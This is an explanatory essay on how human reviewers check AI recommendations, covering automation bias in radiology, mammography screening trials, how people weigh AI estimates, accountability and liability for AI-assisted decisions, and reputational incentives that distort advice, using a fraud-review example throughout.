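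A later and smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings of the same brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 such readings under each condition, so it is uncertain whether very experienced readers are really unaffected by false marks.

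Experiments that supply many wrong suggestions can measure how susceptible readers are to them, but can't establish whether AI makes a screening service better or worse. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI to help find suspicious areas.

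The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, roughly 82 cancers against 93, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. The medical reference service epocrates reports that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% without it, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results, in which screening with AI took 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers.

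So AI can improve a service even if radiologists sometimes follow its mistakes. Because the trial tested the whole arrangement, its main results don't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's marks and how much from having two people read the riskiest cases. They also don't show what would happen without a radiologist, since one still read every mammogram.

### Two mistakes in combining judgments

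A reviewer who resists copying still has to combine the machine's judgment with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 radiologists did this with chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities, sometimes with an AI system's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. They were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, measured against the average opinion of five specialists.

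When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists updated their beliefs. In their best-fitting model:

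log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

The AI's likelihood ratio is the factor by which its estimate should change the odds of disease. An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. Real radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

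Two invented cases show the effects of these mistakes. Suppose the AI has detected something that the radiologist could not see, and its estimate should cut the odds of disease to a tenth. A radiologist who began at 50% should end at 9%, but the formula gives 35%. Now suppose the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20%. The AI's estimate is based on the same shadow. Taken alone, that estimate would triple the odds, but the radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the probability should stay at 20%. The formula gives 28%.

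Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's help without doing harm, but double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates although they should have lowered them. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce the underweighting but could make the double counting worse.

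Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. That conclusion applies to this AI, an image classifier from 2019, and to radiologists who had only brief training with it. Radiologists who received regular feedback might learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own judgment better.

### Less effort when the machine is confident

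A confident recommendation may also lead people to look less carefully. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people online to decide whether factual statements were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely were true. Participants could look things up and earned more for accurate answers.

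They spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This was partly sensible, since there was less left to find out. Overall, the reduced effort did little to lower the quality of people's own evidence. The clearest decline was on statements that the AI rated as very likely false, where the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. Less checking would do more harm if the model's confidence were poorly calibrated, because people would put less effort into the cases where it was confidently wrong.

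A second stage compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, and people without its estimates otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, and people with its estimates otherwise | 74.9% |

People made the system more accurate when they handled the cases where the AI had low confidence. Their judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so people often had information the AI lacked. But showing them the AI's estimates on those cases improved accuracy almost no further, and giving them the final decision on every case made the results less accurate than the AI's alone.

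The participants went wrong for a different reason than the radiologists. They gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight but were too confident in their own evidence. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI's estimates would have raised it by 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. If so, a shop might help new reviewers most by showing them how often they are wrong.

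### Judging first and looking second

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. For example, a fraud reviewer would read the order, enter "allow, 70% sure", and only then see the model's advice to block. The recommendation could not influence that first entry, and the reviewer would have looked at the whole file, including any problems the model failed to flag.

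The second judgment, made after seeing the AI's assessment, is less well protected. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then assessed the same patients with it. Agarwal and colleagues designed this part to study how people update their beliefs, not to test a remedy. But the estimates of underweighting and double counting came partly from these radiologists, so forming a view first evidently did not lead them to combine it correctly with the AI's.

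*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms alone and then reconsidered after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. These self-reports have the weaknesses described earlier, but they suggest that seeing AI output after making a judgment can prompt either a second look at the image or simple reassurance.

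Recording a judgment first may also make people defend it. Reviewers who already put too much weight on their own view, as the fact-checkers did, could then make more false overrides. The extra step also takes time, and a hurried reviewer may enter a guess just to see the model's answer.

The recorded judgment is probably most useful if someone other than the reviewer combines it with the model's. The shop could send disagreements to a third person, as English screening centres do, or use a formula based on past cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate a formula could be if it combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' unaided ones. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating cases with an abnormality from those without, the AI scored 0.85 and the combination 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The gain might be smaller in practice, because people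 who know that a formula will dilute their opinion may exaggerate it.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the system

Reviewers increasingly have to check systems that perform better than they do. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

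A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis to the system's would lower accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. If the physician's errors were independent of the system's, the physician would still be right on 36% of the cases the system got wrong, or about 6% of all the hard cases. Choosing the correct diagnosis every time either had it would then raise accuracy to 89%. In practice, the physician has to recognise those 6% among the far more numerous disagreements in which the system is right. The potential gain is probably smaller as well, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for the physician too.

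The fact-checking study gives a similar picture of what happens as systems improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how their participants would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. People who saw its estimates and made every decision themselves would be right on only 83.0%. The best division of work between Sol and people would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Some of Sol's apparent errors were due to mistakes or ambiguities in the answer key.

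A weaker reviewer can contribute more by supplying information than by judging the whole case again. The radiologists benefited from a clinical history that the AI had never seen. A physician who can't work out the right diagnosis might still notice that the system's diagnosis depends on a symptom the patient never had. A junior fraud reviewer may judge fraud less accurately than the model but can still phone the customer. Checking a fact often takes less skill than solving the case, but it only catches errors that leave something to check. Reviewers who could not have made the judgment themselves will usually miss a subtle misjudgment based on accurate facts.

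### Why copies of one model are not several colleagues

If people lack the skill or speed to check a model's work, an organization might have more copies of the model do it. The copies can work without seeing each other's answers, but they share the same training and usually work from the same file, so their answers differ only at random.

Suppose a model always gets the same 15% of orders wrong because it has learned to treat certain honest customers as thieves. It errs at random 6% of the time on the rest, so its overall error rate is about 20%. The table compares a majority vote among copies of this model with a majority vote among colleagues who each err independently 20% of the time.

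| Number of votes | Error rate, copies of one model | Error rate, independent colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 16% | 10% |
| 21 | 15% | 0.1% |

Adding copies removes the random slips but cannot bring the error rate below 15%. Telling one copy to act as a sceptical senior analyst may change what it looks for, and giving it different records may help more, but it still has the same training as the others.

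Real colleagues are not fully independent either, so 21 of them would do much worse than the table suggests. A different company's model may share some weaknesses with the first if both were trained on similar data. The shop can measure this by running two recommenders on orders whose outcomes it knows and counting how often both get the same order wrong. In this example, a second copy would repeat about three-quarters of the first copy's errors, compared with a fifth for an independent colleague.

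## Who answers for the decision

If the shop blocks the $900 laptop order and the customer turns out to be honest, someone has to explain the decision. The reviewer can share that job with an analyst who recommended the block, but not with a model.

### Causing, answering and being liable

The word "responsible" has several meanings. A person or thing is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about. A person is answerable if others can demand that they justify what they did and bear the consequences if they did it badly. A person or company is legally liable if a court can make them pay for the harm.

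A courier who delivers the laptop to a thief helps cause the loss but doesn't have to justify the decision to ship it. A manager who was on holiday that day may have to explain why the team's rules let the order through. The shop has to return the cardholder's money even if everyone on the team judged the order sensibly. A model that recommended shipping also helps cause the loss, but nobody can hold it accountable for the recommendation.

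Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, separates responsibility, an obligation set out in advance, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to people who matter. Opening the account history may be a responsibility on the analyst's list of duties. A reviewer who notices something odd and ignores it may have to explain why, even if it was on nobody's list.

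*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that courts in the United States and Germany generally use to decide whether a doctor is legally liable. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove a breach, because a competent doctor might have made the same mistake. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether there was a breach after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the opinion of a court-appointed expert often settles the matter.

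### Sharing responsibility and diffusing it

An analyst and a reviewer share responsibility for a decision when the analyst has to answer for the evidence and the reviewer has to answer for accepting it. If the laptop goes to a thief because the analyst never opened the account history and the reviewer never asked about it, both have to account for the mistake.

Responsibility becomes diffuse when the analyst and the reviewer each leave the checking to the other. The analyst skims the file because a reviewer will look at it, and the reviewer approves the advice because an analyst has already looked. Suppose an analyst working alone gets 10% of orders wrong, and a careful reviewer would catch half of those errors, leaving 5%. If both relax, so that the analyst gets 15% wrong and the reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors, 12% of decisions are wrong. That is worse than the analyst working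 alone, even before counting false overrides. Something like this may explain why Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

A model's developer may rely on human reviewers to catch its errors while the reviewers assume that the developer has tested for them. This can happen even though the prospect of a later check doesn't make the model itself skim a file. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, raises this concern about military systems, where a computer aid could weaken its users' sense of moral responsibility and so erode accountability.

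### Taking a colleague's word

Some philosophers think that because a colleague is answerable for what they say, the listener has a special kind of reason to believe them. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) defend versions of this idea, known as the assurance view of testimony, where "testimony" means anything one person tells another.

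The view begins with the difference between telling people something and letting them work it out. In a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Peter Graham gives the example of someone who gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously wanting another beer. Anyone watching has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If that person says "there's beer in the fridge", they also accept responsibility for the listener's believing it.

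In Hinchman's example, a woman tells a man that it is noon. If he gives her statement no weight, she can reasonably feel slighted. She has no such complaint if someone who merely overheard her gives it no weight. The man also doesn't slight her if he doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Similarly, a reviewer can doubt the fraud model's score without doubting the analyst who passes it on.

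The argument about machines builds on this view. For the laptop order, it goes:

1. When the analyst tells the reviewer that the order is fraudulent, the analyst takes responsibility for the truth of that claim and intends the reviewer to recognise this.
2. By doing so, the analyst gives the reviewer the right to demand reasons, and to complain if there are none.
3. This commitment gives the reviewer a reason to believe the claim that is different in kind from ordinary evidence.
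4. Only someone whom others can hold to account can make such a commitment.
5. Nobody can hold a language model to account.
6. A model's output may therefore be evidence of fraud, but it is not an assurance.

Moran and Hinchman were writing about people, and the last three steps extend their view to models. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) supports this extension. It argues that a language model inherits patterns from human testimony in its training text but does not thereby become a speaker who assumes responsibility. A model can write "I take full responsibility for this recommendation", but the sentence doesn't give the reviewer anyone to complain to.

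### Whether an assurance is just more evidence

Evidentialists, who think testimony supports a belief only by being evidence for it, would reject the third step. Graham argues that an assurance is evidence too, "just a distinctive kind". A listener can infer that the speaker probably has good grounds, because otherwise the speaker would not have risked a complaint, and this is an ordinary inference from someone's behaviour.

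Moran's own position makes this objection hard to avoid. Hinchman thinks that only the person addressed receives the special reason, but Moran thinks that someone who overhears the conversation receives it too. Only the person addressed has the right to complain, but anyone who knows about that right can expect the speaker to have reasons. Graham compares this to speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but other drivers can expect most people to keep roughly to the limit because the police might stop them. Such an expectation looks very much like evidence.

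Moran replies that treating speech as evidence would make it suspect, because people always speak on purpose, and a footprint at a crime scene loses its value once a detective learns that someone left it there on purpose. Graham answers that this depends on the person's motive, since a footprint left to help the detective would still be good evidence. Graham also doubts that assurance is the normal case, since small children tell adults where their toys are without guaranteeing anything. Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, narrows the gap further by arguing that the logic by which trust gives a reason to believe also applies to beliefs based on evidence.

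For the decision about this one laptop, the evidentialists seem to be right. The reviewer needs to know whether the analyst is more likely to vouch for a right call than a wrong one. Suppose the analyst is right on 80% of orders, and vouches for 70% of right calls but only 20% of wrong ones. The odds that a call is right start at 4 to 1. They rise to 14 to 1, or about 93%, if the analyst vouches for it, and fall to 3 to 2, or 60%, if the analyst refuses. If 97% of a model's most confident recommendations have been right, such a recommendation by itself is better evidence than the analyst's word.

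The assurance view is more useful after a mistake. If an analyst vouched for a bad call, the reviewer can ask for the grounds and expect the analyst to treat the complaint as legitimate. A reviewer who relied only on a good track record has nobody to question or complain to.

### When a company stands behind its model

One reply is that the developer, or the shop that uses the model, can give the assurance instead. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* allows for this, noting that measurement, review and correction may become possible when a person or institution takes up a model's output. For example, the developer could promise the shop that 95% of the model's recommendations to block are right, and pay compensation if fewer are. This is a real commitment because the developer has people who can explain themselves and money to lose.

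But the promise covers a rate, and the reviewer is deciding about one order. If the model recommends 1,000 blocks and 50 are wrong, the vendor has kept its word and owes the shop nothing for blocking an honest customer's laptop order. The vendor never looked at that order. Hinchman thinks that someone who tells another person something must be able to give a reason when challenged. The vendor can describe how it tested the model, but it would have to rely on the model's own explanation for this particular block, and that explanation may leave out what mattered.

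The vendor also made its promise to the shop. The reviewer knows about the promise but isn't the one it was made to, and the customer is not a party to the contract.

The shop could close these gaps by having a named employee adopt each recommendation and answer for it. This works if the employee checks the file. Moran distinguishes between believing what one says and having the justification one implies, and an employee who clicks "accept" without looking may be sincere only in the first sense. The customer can then complain to someone, but that person had no grounds of their own for the decision.

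### Does accountability improve checking?

Reviewers may check more carefully, and so catch more errors, if they expect to have to explain themselves. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested this with professional pilots in a simulated cockpit. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were significantly more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

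The researchers did not randomly assign how accountable pilots felt, so the study does not establish that accountability works once people take it to heart. Conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case making other pilots feel more accountable would not change how they flew. The pilots may also have expected to answer for their flying before they entered the simulator, which would leave the experimenters little to add.

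Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. Requiring people to explain a decision is less useful if they sincerely misremember what they saw, so an organization that wants to hold reviewers to account should log which records they open.

Experiments with students have been more encouraging. Wilkins reports that *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017), had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers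 held accountable. This is a desirable result because a less reliable aid leaves more errors for the person to catch.

Students may respond more to accountability than pilots do because nobody normally asks students to justify how they watch a gauge. The students also had an experimenter nearby, an influence Wilkins tried to remove in a study of 40 people who played a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their own and the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in perceived workload or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the intended measure of accountability. The evidence is weak because the study had only 40 people and 11 measures.

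Who is asking for the explanation matters too. A review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before deciding and don't know what their audience wants. People who do know may just provide it. A fraud reviewer who has to explain every loss to a manager, and knows that the manager hates fraud, could learn to block more orders without checking any of them better.

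### Advice that is easy to defend

Having to justify a decision can also change which adviser people follow. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people online to estimate the value of a house. Some were deciding whether to sell it (an operating decision), and others were going to report its value on a loan application that a lender would examine (a reporting decision). Participants made a first estimate, received advice from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and then gave a final estimate. The advice was always 6% below their first estimate. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000.

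The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Without the accuracy figure, people gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when reporting to a lender. For someone whose first estimate was $300,000, these weights give final estimates of about $290,500 and $287,000.

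Aghazadeh and colleagues think people see algorithms as objective and therefore easy to defend. In a follow-up experiment, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate.

In the reporting task, learning that the adviser was 90% accurate raised the weight people gave to the human from 0.58 to 0.79 but barely changed the weight they gave to the algorithm, which went from 0.72 to 0.70. When people were deciding whether to sell, the same information raised the weight they gave to both advisers. The researchers suggest that people who expect scrutiny notice the 10% of estimates that are wrong, and forgive a machine less readily than a human for those errors.

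This experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether they caught errors, so it can't show whether accountability improved anyone's judgment. The pressure was also mild. On a seven-point scale, people reporting to a lender rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82, compared with 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell. Still, a reviewer who can say "the model recommended it" may find it easier to defend agreeing than disagreeing, even when the recommendation is wrong.

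### Choosing not to see the reasons

A reviewer who has seen the model's reasons may have to answer for acting on them, which gives some reviewers a motive not to look. The loan experiment that Rand described comes from *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026). Its 2,512 participants chose between pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI system rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%.

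About 80% of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, and others received $1 only if the borrower repaid. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to seek the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem.

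That gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so laziness does not explain it well. People seem to have avoided learning that race or gender had affected the rating. They had some reason to, because those who did learn this were 7.4 points more likely to move towards splitting the loans equally, which could cost them the bonus.

In one study, participants could penalise others who had followed a biased recommendation for profit. They imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part in it. A reviewer who skips the explanation may therefore be blamed more for following a biased recommendation.

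Some people skipped explanations for a more innocent reason, apparently because they didn't see how useful the explanations would be. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a rating that depended on the gap would now deserve much less trust, yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only after the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

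A fraud reviewer could easily make the same mistake. After learning from a phone call that the customer has moved house, the reviewer may feel they no longer need the model's reasons. But the call undermines a recommendation to block the order if the model based it on the new address, and matters much less if the model based it on three chargebacks. Chan's experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people avoid a machine's reasons more than a colleague's.

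### Blame for disagreeing with a machine

When a reviewer wrongly disagrees with a model, the model's output becomes evidence that the error could have been avoided. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

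| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when an AI system had found the bleed, and slightly more leniently when the AI had missed it too. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it doesn't.

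A later experiment by the same group varied how the radiologist worked. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI system's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Recording a judgment first may thus protect a reviewer from blame even when it fails to prevent the error.

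Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, thinks that fear of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who used such a tool said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode it. If that concern makes them accept more of the tool's warnings, they will wrongly override fewer correct warnings but also catch fewer false alarms.

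### Blame for following a machine

The mock jurors judged a radiologist who should have listened to the AI. Other studies include cases in which following the AI's advice led to harm. Kevin Tobia and colleagues first studied such cases with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany.

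Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system before choosing a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

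| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Accepted its advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected its advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted its advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected its advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

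Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. That support raised US adults' ratings by 0.42 points for either dose. It raised German doctors' ratings of the nonstandard dose by 0.76 points, but their 0.24-point difference for the standard dose could easily be due to chance. The AI's support had some effect on German adults' ratings of the standard dose and almost no effect on their ratings of the nonstandard one.

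Legal scholars had worried that liability would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI. These results suggest the opposite, at least for US adults and German doctors, who judged a doctor more leniently for giving a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice than for giving one against it. None of the participants heard lawyers argue or deliberated with other jurors, and a difference of half a point on a rating scale might not change a verdict.

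### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a system fails and the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

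In the UK Post Office case, faulty software produced false figures, and prosecutors blamed sub-postmasters who could neither inspect nor correct the software.

The mock-juror studies fit Elish's description less well. In the version that produced the harshest verdicts, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the radiologist wasn't taking the blame for a system failure. When the AI also missed the bleed, half of the jurors still sided against the radiologist, which is closer to what Elish described. But the radiologist had examined the scan and could have found the bleed without help. Jurors also judged only the radiologist, so the study can't show whether they would have shifted blame to the hospital or the developer if given the option.

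The chemotherapy experiment mostly suggests the opposite. US adults judged a doctor who gave a harmful dose on the AI's advice more leniently than one who gave the same dose against its advice. They seem to have shifted some of the blame from the doctor to the AI.

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They held a public body more responsible when it had built the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. A public body could therefore reduce its share of the blame by buying the system, though the survey did not measure where the rest of the blame went. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, people also wanted AI systems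 to justify their advice and seemed willing to scrutinise an AI judge as closely as a human one.

These experiments did not vary how much control the human had, which is central to Elish's argument. If a fraud reviewer has ten minutes per order and access to the account history, it is fair to ask why they accepted bad advice. A reviewer who has to clear an order every twenty seconds can check very little, so the manager who set that pace bears more of the responsibility.

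## What the recommender stands to lose

A reviewer with twenty seconds per order can check very little, so they have to consider whether the recommender would have given the advice without good grounds. That depends partly on what the recommender stands to lose. If the analyst wrongly advises blocking the $900 laptop order, they may lose some standing with colleagues or part of a bonus. A model has no standing or bonus to lose, although its training may have made it behave as if it had.

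### When a recommendation is worth the risk

Suppose the analyst can either make a recommendation or say "I can't tell". A right recommendation earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I can't tell" earns nothing. If the analyst has a probability p of being right, a recommendation earns an average of

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4, the analyst should make a recommendation only when more than 80% sure. If c = 0, the analyst should always guess, because a wrong answer is no worse for them than silence.

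The penalty makes advice more informative by filtering out recommendations the recommender is unsure about. An analyst might be 95% sure about 400 orders, 75% sure about 300 and 55% sure about another 300, and be right at those rates.

| Cost of a wrong call (c) | Confidence needed | Recommendations | Share that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 1,000 | 77% |
| 2 | 67% | 700 | 86% |
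| 4 | 80% | 400 | 95% |

At c = 4, the reviewer can rely on a recommendation much more, even without asking questions. The analyst's silence also shows which 600 orders need a closer look. But somebody else has to judge those orders, and the filter fails if the analyst feels 90% sure about calls that are right 60% of the time.

The penalty can also be too high. With the costs Amarasinghe and colleagues used, blocking a fraudulent payment saves three times its value and blocking an honest one loses 0.8 times its value. If orders go through unless the analyst objects, c should be 0.8/3, or about 0.27, and the analyst should advise blocking whenever the chance of fraud is above 21%. A manager who blames the analyst for a wrong block as much as they praise a right one sets c at 1. The analyst will then keep quiet about an order with a 40% chance of fraud, even though the shop should block it.

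### Following the first opinion

Managers usually judge an analyst's skill by comparing the analyst's advice with what happened, rather than by awarding points for it. An analyst who cares about that judgment may give the advice that looks most skilled, even if they believe something else.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this can lead managers to copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. The same logic applies to two fraud analysts. Suppose half of all analysts are skilled. Skilled analysts all notice the same clues and read an order correctly 80% of the time, while unskilled ones guess at random. Half of the orders are fraudulent, and the truth always comes out later.

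The first analyst says an order is fraudulent. The second reads it as honest, but knows that the two readings are equally reliable, so the chance of fraud is 50%. If the manager expects both analysts to report what they see, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities that the second analyst is skilled:

| Second analyst's advice | Order was fraudulent | Order was honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees that it is fraud | 65% | 46% |
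| Says it is honest | 13% | 53% |

The second analyst's rating averages 56% after agreeing with the first and 33% after disagreeing. Skilled analysts never disagree in this example, so a disagreement means that at least one of the two is unskilled. An analyst who is wrong alone looks much worse than one who is wrong along with the other, because two skilled analysts could both have been unlucky. The second analyst therefore gets a better rating by copying the first, which leaves the manager with only one opinion that looks like two.

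Scharfstein and Stein thought that such copying depended on skilled people tending to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that it can occur without that assumption. If the evidence favours fraud even slightly before anyone speaks, a first analyst who calls it fraud can make fraud seem so likely that the second looks best by agreeing, whatever they saw. Blind second readings remove this temptation because the second analyst doesn't know the first's opinion.

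### Shading advice toward the expected answer

Reputation can distort the advice of a single analyst too. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who sees some private evidence and reports it to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the truth and judges how well informed the expert was, and the expert cares only about that judgment.

In the simplest version, with two possible answers, the expert reports honestly only if the initial probability of the likelier answer is no higher than the expert's accuracy. Suppose 90% of orders are legitimate and the analyst reads 80% of each kind correctly. Of every 1,000 orders, the analyst will see signs of fraud in 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 180 of the 900 legitimate ones. An order with these signs therefore has a 31% chance of being fraudulent. An analyst who wants to be right will call it legitimate and be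 right 69% of the time.

The shop loses a valuable warning, because with the costs above it should block any order with more than a 21% chance of fraud. If 30% of orders were fraudulent, the same signs would mean a 63% chance of fraud, and the analyst could report them without risking their reputation.

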